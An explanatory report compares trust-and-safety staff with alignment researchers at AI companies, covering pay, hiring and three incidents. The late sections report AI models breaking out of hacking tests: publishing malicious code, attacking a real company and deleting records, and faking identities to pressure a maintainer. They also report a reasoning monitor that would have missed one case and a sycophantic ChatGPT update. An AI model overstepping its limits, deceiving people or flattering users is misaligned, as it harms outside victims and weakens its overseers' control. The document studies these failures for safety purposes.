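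In surveys, AI researchers in general express more concern about present harms than about existential threats. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to see whether public debate reflected their opinions. Karanam, a member of the team, asked in a title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey "suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 per cent of a global pool of researchers were concerned about misinformation, 65 per cent about the use of personal data without consent, and 59 per cent about cybercrime. Platform teams have dealt with all of these for years. If AI companies hire from the same pool, many of their engineers may find a trust-and-safety colleague's worries more familiar than an alignment researcher's.

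### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

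Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions.

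In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distracting people from those harms would have lowered the ratings. The third experiment found a smaller rise for immediate harms that could have been chance.

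One result did hint that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The drop disappeared when they repeated the question in a last experiment with 4,800 new participants. In that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

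This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, though years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly for companies, people answering a questionnaire can say they are more worried about both kinds of harm, but a manager with ten posts to fill can't give seven to each team. Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers could therefore agree completely about the risks and still compete for money and people.

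The two communities could also be allies when someone else controls the budget. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares them to environmentalists, some of whom care most about birds and others about rising seas. Both groups of environmentalists have far more in common with each other than with fossil fuel companies.

### What a study inside a company would have to measure

The difference over methods is the finding most likely to hold inside AI companies, because people take their training with them to a new job. A researcher who distrusts interviews at a university will probably distrust them at OpenAI. Hoes and Gilardi's result matters to companies indirectly, because customers and voters may want action on both kinds of harm.

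The homophily percentages measure co-authorship, so they don't apply to staff inside a company. Scholars choose their co-authors, while managers assign company staff to projects, and an investigator and a researcher can fix a fault together without writing a paper. A study of a company would need records of joint work, such as shared incident reports, reviews of each other's documents and time on the same projects. It would also need to account for the size of each group. In a company with 300 trust-and-safety staff and 100 alignment researchers, 62.5 per cent of contacts would fall within a group if everyone mixed at random, so a figure of 70 per cent would show only mild separation.

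Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers can attend the same meeting every week without changing anything. To test whether information from one group affects the other's work, a study could follow a sample of user-reported harms through the company and record whether each one reached anyone who trains models, how long that took, and whether the next model behaved differently. It could also trace reports in the other direction, from an alignment researcher who finds a new kind of deception to the staff who watch for it in use.

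A study of whether the two groups compete would need data on requests for staff and computing power, including those that executives refused. Headcounts can mislead because, if a company doubles in size, both teams may grow even though one keeps losing positions to the other. It would also help to know how many hours alignment researchers spend on urgent incidents, and whose work stops when a launch is near. A survey could force a choice, for example by asking respondents to divide ten new positions between the two groups, and the answers could be compared with what executives actually did.

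Staff might not answer honestly if their managers could see the replies. Three people outside universities whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that the lack of formal ethics review made research on people harder. A university partner could supply that review and keep individual answers confidential. The study should begin before a reorganisation and include a similar company that isn't reorganising. Otherwise, a fall in joint work after a merger might be due only to a busy season of launches.

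## Hiring, pay, promotion and prestige

AI companies don't publish their pay and promotion records, but California and New York require most employers to include salary ranges in job advertisements. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally offered alignment researchers more than trust-and-safety staff of roughly similar seniority. The gap was large at Anthropic and small in one comparison at Google, and a few policy jobs paid as well as research. Competition for people who can train large models probably explains most of the gap. Prestige may also matter, but job advertisements are poor evidence of it.

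### Advertised pay in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each had at least one trust-and-safety job and at least one alignment job. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) is a job running the daily review of suspected child abuse material, and its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a job running experiments on risks from powerful future models. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* describes an experienced generalist who investigates new kinds of abuse and builds procedures that others can run. OpenAI's alignment counterpart is *Researcher, Alignment*.

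The closest pair at Google is *Product Policy Lead, Generative AI* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). The table also includes OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a job between the two groups that involves deciding how models should answer questions about dangerous biology and chemistry.

| Job | Background | Base pay | Publishing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
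| Anthropic: enforcement analyst | Trust and safety or moderation, including child-safety cases | $245,000–285,000 | Not mentioned | July 2026 |
| Anthropic: alignment researcher | Software or machine-learning engineering, some research | $350,000–500,000 | Past papers an advantage | March 2026 |
| OpenAI: senior operations analyst | At least 8 years in trust and safety, investigations or similar work | $252,000–335,000 | Not mentioned | September 2026 |
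| OpenAI: model policy manager | Biology, chemistry or biosecurity, and experience of policies for models | $207,000–295,000 | Not a stated duty | August 2026 |
| OpenAI: alignment researcher | Doctorate or equivalent research experience | $295,000–500,000 | Not mentioned | November 2026 |
| Google: policy lead | 7 years in policy, law, trust and safety, or technology | $165,000–239,000 | Not mentioned | April 2026 |
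| Google DeepMind: alignment engineer | 3 years in software or machine learning | $174,000–253,000 | Part of the general job description | July 2026 |

(OpenAI doesn't date its advertisements, so its dates are months when they were online. The others are posting dates; Anthropic posted the alignment job on 6 March.)

At the midpoint of each range, Anthropic offers its alignment researcher 60 per cent more than its enforcement analyst, OpenAI offers its alignment researcher 35 per cent more than its operations analyst, and Google offers its alignment engineer 6 per cent more than its policy lead. Anthropic's two ranges don't overlap. Google's small gap is a little misleading, because the policy lead job requires seven years' experience and the engineer job requires three. Google's *Policy Specialist, Policy Enablement and Delivery* job requires five years and offers $136,000–196,000, and the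 engineer's midpoint is 29 per cent above the midpoint of that range. Both jobs have a 15 per cent bonus target.

Comparing different jobs can also narrow the gap. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* lists an Anthropic enforcement analyst for violence and extremism at $285,000–330,000, which cuts the alignment researcher's pay advantage from 60 to 38 per cent. OpenAI's *Product Policy Manager* offered a flat $345,000, just below the midpoint of the $250,000–445,000 it offered alignment researchers earlier in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* (2026), a post for someone with eight years in AI ethics and safety, starts at $252,000, about where the alignment engineer's range ends.

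The midpoint of OpenAI's pay range for alignment researchers has since risen by about 14 per cent. Over a similar period, its range for model policy managers fell by about 13 per cent from the $255,000–325,000 given in *Model Policy Manager* (2026), which OpenAI posted in January. The two model policy advertisements could be for different grades or specialisms, so the fall may not be a pay cut.

Seven advertisements are too few to show what either group earns on average. Each range shows what a company might offer a new hire, and some ranges cover several grades. All three companies also offer shares without stating how many, and at a fast-growing company the shares can be worth more than the salary. The comparison also leaves out the people who do much of the content review. Anthropic's child-safety analyst trains and supervises "review partners", apparently outside firms, and moderators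 at such firms have usually earned far less than the technology company's own staff. Including them in the table would probably make the pay gap much wider.

### Platforms, forums and fellowships

Most trust-and-safety staff at AI companies previously did similar work elsewhere. *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* (Huang, Woo and Palazzolo) reports that OpenAI had hired a "massive number" of former Meta employees. Many of them took product and business jobs, but they brought colleagues who knew how a large platform handles abuse. Dave Willner had already come from Facebook, and Jacob Klein worked at Coinbase and Google before joining Anthropic.

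People also enter trust and safety from law and policy. Google prefers its policy lead to have a law degree, an MBA or another master's. Investigators can come from security. For its *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* job, OpenAI accepts five years in incident response or threat intelligence and doesn't require a previous job with "policy" in the title. The job pays $261,000–290,000. Few of these jobs are purely clerical. Anthropic wants its child-safety analyst to query databases in SQL, and OpenAI expects its senior analyst to build prototype tools without waiting for engineers.

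Alignment researchers need to show that they can do research, but they don't always need a doctorate, although trust-and-safety practitioners complain that the field is built around doctorates. Anthropic tells candidates that they need no formal credentials, but on the same page asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Google DeepMind accepts a bachelor's degree or practical experience for its alignment engineer. OpenAI counts success in mathematics contests and competitive programming as evidence of ability for its alignment science job. Doctorates matter more at higher grades. DeepMind (2026) requires a senior staff scientist working on the safety of its Gemini models to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, six years of machine learning experience and at least one published paper.

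*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how people enter the field before they apply for a job, and identifies four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read an argument about AI risk on a forum, get advice from a careers organisation, enter a competition and write up the result where established researchers will see it. Fellowships, which usually last a few months, add a salary, a mentor and a project to show employers. Google DeepMind's alignment team has advertised positions on LessWrong, where its researchers answered applicants' questions in the comments.

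Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities also spread the community's moral convictions, many of them from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Newcomers learn which problems are important from people who may later judge their applications. This could help explain why so many alignment researchers worry about catastrophe, though people who already worry about it are also more likely to seek out the forums. The study covers the wider community, so we can't tell from it what share of the researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic entered the field this way.

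The two routes exclude different people. An alignment applicant can run a small experiment on a home computer and publish it, but needs spare time, savings or a fellowship to do so. A trust-and-safety applicant needs a previous employer, because nobody can investigate fraud rings at home or show a new employer confidential case files from the last job.

The routes into the two kinds of work do overlap. The *Opportunities Board* lists Anthropic's extremism analyst job under "AI safety & policy" and describes it as a way to have a direct impact on an important cause, so a reader who came to the site worried about extinction could end up reviewing terrorist propaganda. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his move after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful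 AI might arrive and how badly it might go. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the written specification for it. That work is close to model policy, a job that might equally well go to a former content-policy manager.

### What earns a promotion

Alignment researchers can build a reputation outside their company. OpenAI expects publishable results from its alignment scientists. It asks for the same in *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job ad for someone to study whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to supervise it. A researcher who publishes can show the paper to a rival employer, who may then make a better offer. A senior operations analyst at OpenAI improves things like speed, coverage and the quality of decisions, which a manager can see but outsiders generally can't.

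Senior trust-and-safety jobs take a long time to reach. Google DeepMind's *Director, Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences, DeepMind* (2026) specifies 15 years' experience and a salary of $264,000–366,000. The minimum is only $11,000 above the maximum for an alignment engineer with three years' experience. The director's bonus target is 30 per cent, twice the engineer's, so the difference grows to about $52,000 if both receive the full bonus. The director also manages a large international team. OpenAI's senior operations analyst has no such duty, so managing people isn't the only way to advance.

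In *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020), the journalist Karen Hao described a "unified technical ladder" at OpenAI, on which salary depended partly on how far employees had absorbed the company's charter, a statement of its mission to make very capable AI benefit everyone. Employees at a middle grade had to understand and internalise the charter, and those near the top had to uphold it and hold colleagues to it. This suggests an advantage for people who had joined because of the mission and could talk about it fluently. However, the ladder was for technical staff and predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how OpenAI promotes trust-and-safety staff today.

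Alignment research can also lead to a board seat. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in 2026, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, called his work "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions", according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano had also worked on AI safety in government, so research wasn't his only qualification.

### Disturbing material and night shifts

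Anthropic warns applicants for the child-safety job that they will regularly see sexual material involving children, along with content that may be violent or psychologically disturbing. It offers "wellness resources and support" and prefers people who have designed such support for reviewers. OpenAI tells applicants for its senior analyst job that they may see concerning content and need resilience. Google gives a similar warning for its policy lead job, even though the work is mostly writing rules and advising on products.

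Emergencies require some trust-and-safety staff to work unsocial hours. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* includes on-call duty shared by the policy and enforcement teams. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* is for a team that covers the highest-priority cases around the clock. Keeping one person on duty continuously takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or sickness. At YouTube, which has had longer to organise this work, Google's *Policy Enforcement Manager, YPP, YouTube Trust and Safety Operations* (2026) requires weekend and holiday shifts and pays $117,000–167,000.

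None of the alignment job advertisements mentions on-call work or disturbing material. Some alignment researchers do encounter disturbing material, particularly those who test whether a model will produce it. But they can usually choose when to run the test, and the person in the test conversation is often fictional.

Economists expect employers to pay more for unpleasant work when the jobs are otherwise alike, because workers could take the more pleasant job instead. The advertisements show little sign of this. Anthropic offers its child-safety analyst less than its extremism analyst, though the grades may differ, and offers both less than alignment researchers. Any premium companies pay for reading abuse material is too small to offset the higher market value of alignment researchers' skills.

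The worst documented strain came just after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Hao and Charlie Warzel, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), reported that the sudden traffic repeatedly crashed OpenAI's servers and its tool for monitoring activity. People opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit given to each new account. OpenAI moved members of its already small trust-and-safety staff from other kinds of abuse to this fraud, which was costing money and letting banned users return. Some employees struggled with their mental health, and others learned that a colleague had lost their job only when the person disappeared from the company's chat system.

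Hao and Warzel describe OpenAI at a time when it had underestimated its own product. The company has hired many more people since, so their account is weak evidence about conditions in 2026. But it shows how quickly a trust-and-safety team can lose control of its priorities, since a specialist in child safety or harassment could have become a fraud investigator within days.

### Abbott's theory of professional prestige

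In *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981), the sociologist Andrew Abbott proposed that the public admires people who confront disorder directly, whereas professionals most respect colleagues whose work is "pure". Pure work deals with the profession's own technical problems, after someone else has removed the confusing human details. A surgeon, for example, may see a patient only after a family doctor has turned weeks of vague complaints into a diagnosis. The family doctor also has to deal with the patient's fears, job and marriage. On Abbott's theory, this is one reason other doctors rank the surgeon higher. He also thought that professionals tend to withdraw from front-line work as they advance, because doing so earns their colleagues' respect.

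AI companies have a similar chain. A reviewer reads a frightening conversation, an enforcement analyst decides which rule applies, and a policy writer groups many such decisions into a category. By the time an alignment researcher sees the problem, it may be a model's measurable tendency to agree with users, with no named person involved and nobody waiting for a reply. Abbott's theory would predict that each step earns more respect than the one before.

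Google's advertised pay follows that order. The YouTube enforcement manager earns less than the policy specialist, who earns less than the policy lead. But Google asks them for four, five and seven years' experience respectively, which could explain the whole difference.

Other evidence fits less well. The purest alignment work is theoretical, yet AI companies mostly advertise for people who can run experiments, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind want alignment staff to get their methods into products. Anthropic calls child safety one of its highest-priority harm areas, although a company recruiting for a distressing job has an obvious reason to stress the job's importance. Abbott was comparing members of the same profession, whereas trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers have different training, go to different conferences and face different expectations from employers, so they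 may be two professions whose relative standing depends on something else.

The theory is probably more useful inside trust and safety, where people do rise from reviewing cases to writing policy. To test it across both groups, someone would have to ask employees and the public to rank the jobs by how much they respect them. If Abbott is right, the child-safety analyst should rank higher on the public's list than on the employees'.

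### Scarce skills, product work and founders' beliefs

The scarcity of machine-learning skills explains the pay gap better. A researcher who can train large models could also make them more capable, and every AI company wants people who can do that. Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in May 2024. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping rivals recruit researchers like Leike. If so, employing respected alignment researchers may help a company attract others, which gives it another reason to pay them well.

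Rare knowledge doesn't command a high salary by itself. Few people understand both pathogen research and how to write policies for AI models, but the model policy manager role has the lowest pay range of the three OpenAI jobs in the table. Fewer technology companies compete to hire biologists. Trust-and-safety veterans have also had fewer companies competing for them since several large platforms cut their teams.

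Trust-and-safety departments also employ people with the scarce skills. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* places engineers who train models to detect harm in a department called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Comparing these engineers with the analysts in that department, and with alignment researchers of the same grade, would help separate the value of the skill from the standing of the department.

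Another possible explanation is that companies treat trust and safety as a cost of selling the product. OpenAI's structure gives this some support. Its *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* (2026), at $189,000–280,000, belongs to the "Go To Market" department, which handles sales, and its *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* places trust-and-safety analysts in Dublin within customer support. Its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), at $250,000–445,000, belongs to "Research". Companies often try to keep support costs down, so an analyst whose manager runs customer support may find it harder to win a raise than a researcher whose manager runs research. But working close to the product doesn't necessarily mean low pay, since OpenAI's product policy managers help decide what the company can launch and some earn as much as researchers.

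Founders' beliefs might also matter. People committed to safety research founded Anthropic, so it might be expected to pay alignment researchers especially well, followed by OpenAI and then Google, a much older company with thousands of other engineers. The gaps of 60, 35 and 6 per cent follow that order, but using Anthropic's extremism analyst and Google's policy specialist instead changes them to 38, 35 and 29 per cent, which are too close to be strong evidence. Founders who care about alignment may show it mainly by hiring more researchers or giving them more computing power, which job advertisements don't show.

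### Andrea Vallone's move to alignment

Andrea Vallone's career shows that someone can move from policy work to alignment. She spent three years at OpenAI, where she built the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cites a November 2025 WIRED report that she would leave at the end of the year. On 15 January 2026, The Verge's *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* reported that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* names Leike as her new manager.

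She may have started on the platform side. *Andrea V*, a profile on The Org that omits the surname, lists a model-safety job at OpenAI, earlier work on product policy at Facebook and at the public relations firm Edelman, and a degree in English and psychology. If the profile is hers, she reached an alignment team without the usual technical degree.

Model policy gave her a way to turn policy judgement into research. The Verge credits her with helping to develop training processes for rule-based rewards. In this method, developers break a policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "refuses the request" or "lectures the user". A model estimates how well each statement describes a given reply, and training adds the results to the ordinary reward:

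total reward = *r* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *r* is the score from the usual reward model, each *s* measures how true one statement is of the reply, and each *w* is a weight, negative for things the developers want to discourage. If "lectures the user" has a weight of −2, a reply that clearly does so loses about two points. When the policy changes, developers can alter a statement or a weight without paying people to rate thousands of new replies. Someone who understands content policy can contribute a great deal, because a badly chosen statement will train the wrong behaviour even if the mathematics is good.

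In her last year at OpenAI, Vallone led research on how a model should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or mental distress, which she called "a question with almost no established precedents". Platform staff did have years of experience with users in crisis, but they had mostly dealt with what one person posted for others to see, while she had to decide what the product itself should reply. On Abbott's theory, she had made a messy human problem pure enough for a research team. A simpler reading is that two companies needed someone who understood both the users and the training.

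Her reasons for leaving are less clear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* names her among several people who left as OpenAI moved resources towards improving ChatGPT. It links some of those departures to disagreements over resources, but doesn't establish that hers was one of them.

Moving into alignment research is probably harder from enforcement, where people have less chance to do research. Anthropic's alignment team includes a group for "Safeguards Research", which works on resisting attacks and detecting harmful use automatically, so a child-safety analyst would already know many of the problems. The analyst would still need substantial engineering experience and have to pass interviews conducted entirely in Python.

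## What happened when a problem fell to both groups

Since 2025, three problems have involved both a faulty model and people it harmed or could have harmed: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, conversations with people in distress, and AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests. The published accounts rarely name departments, but they describe who noticed the problem, who could act on it and what the tests had missed. OpenAI already had research relevant to the flattering update but did not use it when deciding to launch. Clinicians, policy writers and researchers worked together on the conversations with people in distress, and that work has the best published results of the three. The break-ins exposed gaps in the methods of both trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers.

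### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

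The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's practice replies on several things, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and the weight of each score shapes what the model learns. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

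A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's main score by one point and raises its score from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by two. If the main score counts for 80 per cent of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4). At 60 per cent, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8), so training now encourages flattery, which it previously discouraged.

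OpenAI asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Before the launch, some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, though, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Formal tests of the update's behaviour found little wrong, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. But the new training also used the thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up would do well in the trial whether or not it had become more useful.

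The testers were uneasy about the update, but users liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, but it does explain which tests could have stopped the launch. Those tests mostly covered malicious users trying to cause direct harm, along with some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests of deception mainly to track progress, and it had no sycophancy test in the release process. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, where a model copies the user's attitudes, but that work hadn't become part of the process either.

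The launch tests therefore mostly reflected the trust-and-safety threat model, in which the danger comes from the user. They also needed the kind of test an alignment researcher would run, such as asking the model the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and measuring how often the model switched sides. A trust-and-safety specialist could have explained why a small increase in agreement might matter to someone in a crisis. Putting both groups under one manager probably would not have been enough, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The staff who saw a problem needed a rule that gave their judgement some weight against good usage figures.

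OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behaviour problems, including deception and personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions, and it began adding sycophancy tests to the release process.

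The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's explanation resembled a good "outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service fails, except that the fault was in a model's personality (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". A team that reads users' complaints might spot that sort of change before researchers do.

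### Conversations about self-harm and dependence

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better tests of how a model responds to emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It did have rules for its human reviewers, who could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to somebody else. They did not refer self-harm cases. OpenAI said this was to respect people's privacy, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. Trust-and-safety teams are used to writing such rules, but a rule about calling the police doesn't determine how the chatbot responds to the user.

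OpenAI brought in more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). HODL FM reported from the announcement that the experts included psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and that they helped define good behaviour and judged the model's replies. The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote taxonomies of the conversations that can arise on these subjects and the replies it does or doesn't want.

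A user might tell a chatbot that it understands them better than their friends do. A clinician can explain when this is ordinary affection and when it suggests that the person is withdrawing from other people. A policy writer has to put that distinction into words that work across many different conversations. A researcher then needs many examples of good and bad replies, a way to train the model on them, and a second set of conversations to check the result. Andrea Vallone led this research at OpenAI.

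OpenAI deployed the new version on 3 October 2025 and published scores for it and the August version. Each score in the table is the share of replies that met OpenAI's rules. The last column shows how much the share of replies that broke the rules fell.

| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
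| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |

The August version did worst on mental health and emotional reliance, where OpenAI had only just written the tests. It already responded fairly well when a user expressed an intent to self-harm, a problem that platforms had worked on for years and that OpenAI's launch tests already covered. Most of OpenAI's other published scores, such as those for harassment and sexual content, also rose a little, but the score for extremism slipped from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent. The drop is small, but it is a reason to rerun all the abuse tests whenever researchers retrain a model for something else.

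The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. OpenAI's headline figure was 65–80 per cent fewer failing replies. On difficult conversations, the reductions compared with the older GPT-4o were 39 per cent for psychosis and mania, 52 per cent for self-harm and suicide, and 42 per cent for emotional reliance (The Star, 2025). OpenAI also warned that the error rates in its tests did not represent ordinary use.

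These figures measure whether the model follows OpenAI's definitions, which the clinicians helped write. They don't measure whether users were better off. A lonely person could receive only approved replies and still stop seeing friends. Finding out would mean following users over time, with their consent, and asking about their lives outside the chatbot. Social scientists and experienced platform staff know more about how to do that than most alignment researchers do.

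The project still changed more than a crisis line or a retrained model could have alone. OpenAI added emotional dependence to its safety tests, as heise online's *ChatGPT* reported. The company also introduced break reminders during long sessions and expanded its links to mental health hotlines.

Later work addressed risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI developed "safety summaries" to give ChatGPT more context in conversations about self-harm or harm to others. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ChatGPT worse for ordinary users, but it isn't evidence that they help people at risk. OpenAI added that it might try similar methods for biology and cyber safety, so a preparedness team could end up benefiting from a method developed for people in crisis.

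### Claude breaks into real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as PBS reported. Anthropic later published a detailed assessment of what its Claude models had done.

The models were taking hacking tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, in which they had to find information hidden on a practice machine. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests. Each company therefore controlled part of the setup, and people outside both companies bore the risk.

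In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

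The owners of these systems were victims, just as they would have been if a human had hacked them. They had not agreed to take part in a test, and someone had to find them and tell them what had happened. But Anthropic had no malicious user to ban, because nobody had asked Claude to attack these organisations.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, it found others that the search had missed, including a January break-in that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software picked out the 9.2 million (2 per cent) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. A platform looking for abuse would work in much the same way, running a quick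 filter first and then reviewing what remained more carefully.

Anthropic's first diagnosis was wrong, or at least too generous. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

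Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned towards the answer that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuit of the task. It found no hidden goals and no attempt to conceal evidence. Alignment researchers know how to investigate this sort of question. A fraud investigator can establish what a suspect did but can't rerun the events with different information, as researchers can with a model.

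Trust-and-safety methods did well in another part of the assessment. The classifiers that watch for cyber misuse in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed Mythos 5, because it wrongly judged from the reasoning that nothing was real. The classifiers could not have replaced the monitor, since leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test. Still, alignment researchers have put a lot of hope in reading models' reasoning, and that method would have failed in the worst incident.

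The tests also lacked instructions stating which systems Claude was allowed to attack, which a policy writer might have supplied. When researchers added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer rules might therefore have prevented that incident, but would probably have done less to restrain Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since tightened its test environments, added monitoring and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers these incidents and a separate one in Britain. The company also built new tests based on what went wrong. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but 30 per cent is still a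 high rate of severely harmful behaviour. TechSpot reported that the company acknowledged both a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned", and the evidence supports both.

### Fake accounts with nobody behind them

The British incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

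Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, in the worst instance, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. Trust-and-safety investigators have spent years tracing groups of fake accounts that pose as independent people, so they would have recognised this tactic, but they would have expected a person to be running the accounts.

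AISI's red team, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses, had spent more than two years testing protections against people who try to get harmful help from a model, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. AISI had less reason to expect that a model would deceive strangers without being asked to. The testers accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods, and they hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people. AISI said it had not been clear "such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, Cyber Daily reported. In effect, the testers had relied on the companies' alignment researchers to have already dealt with the problem.

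In October, AISI published a further investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

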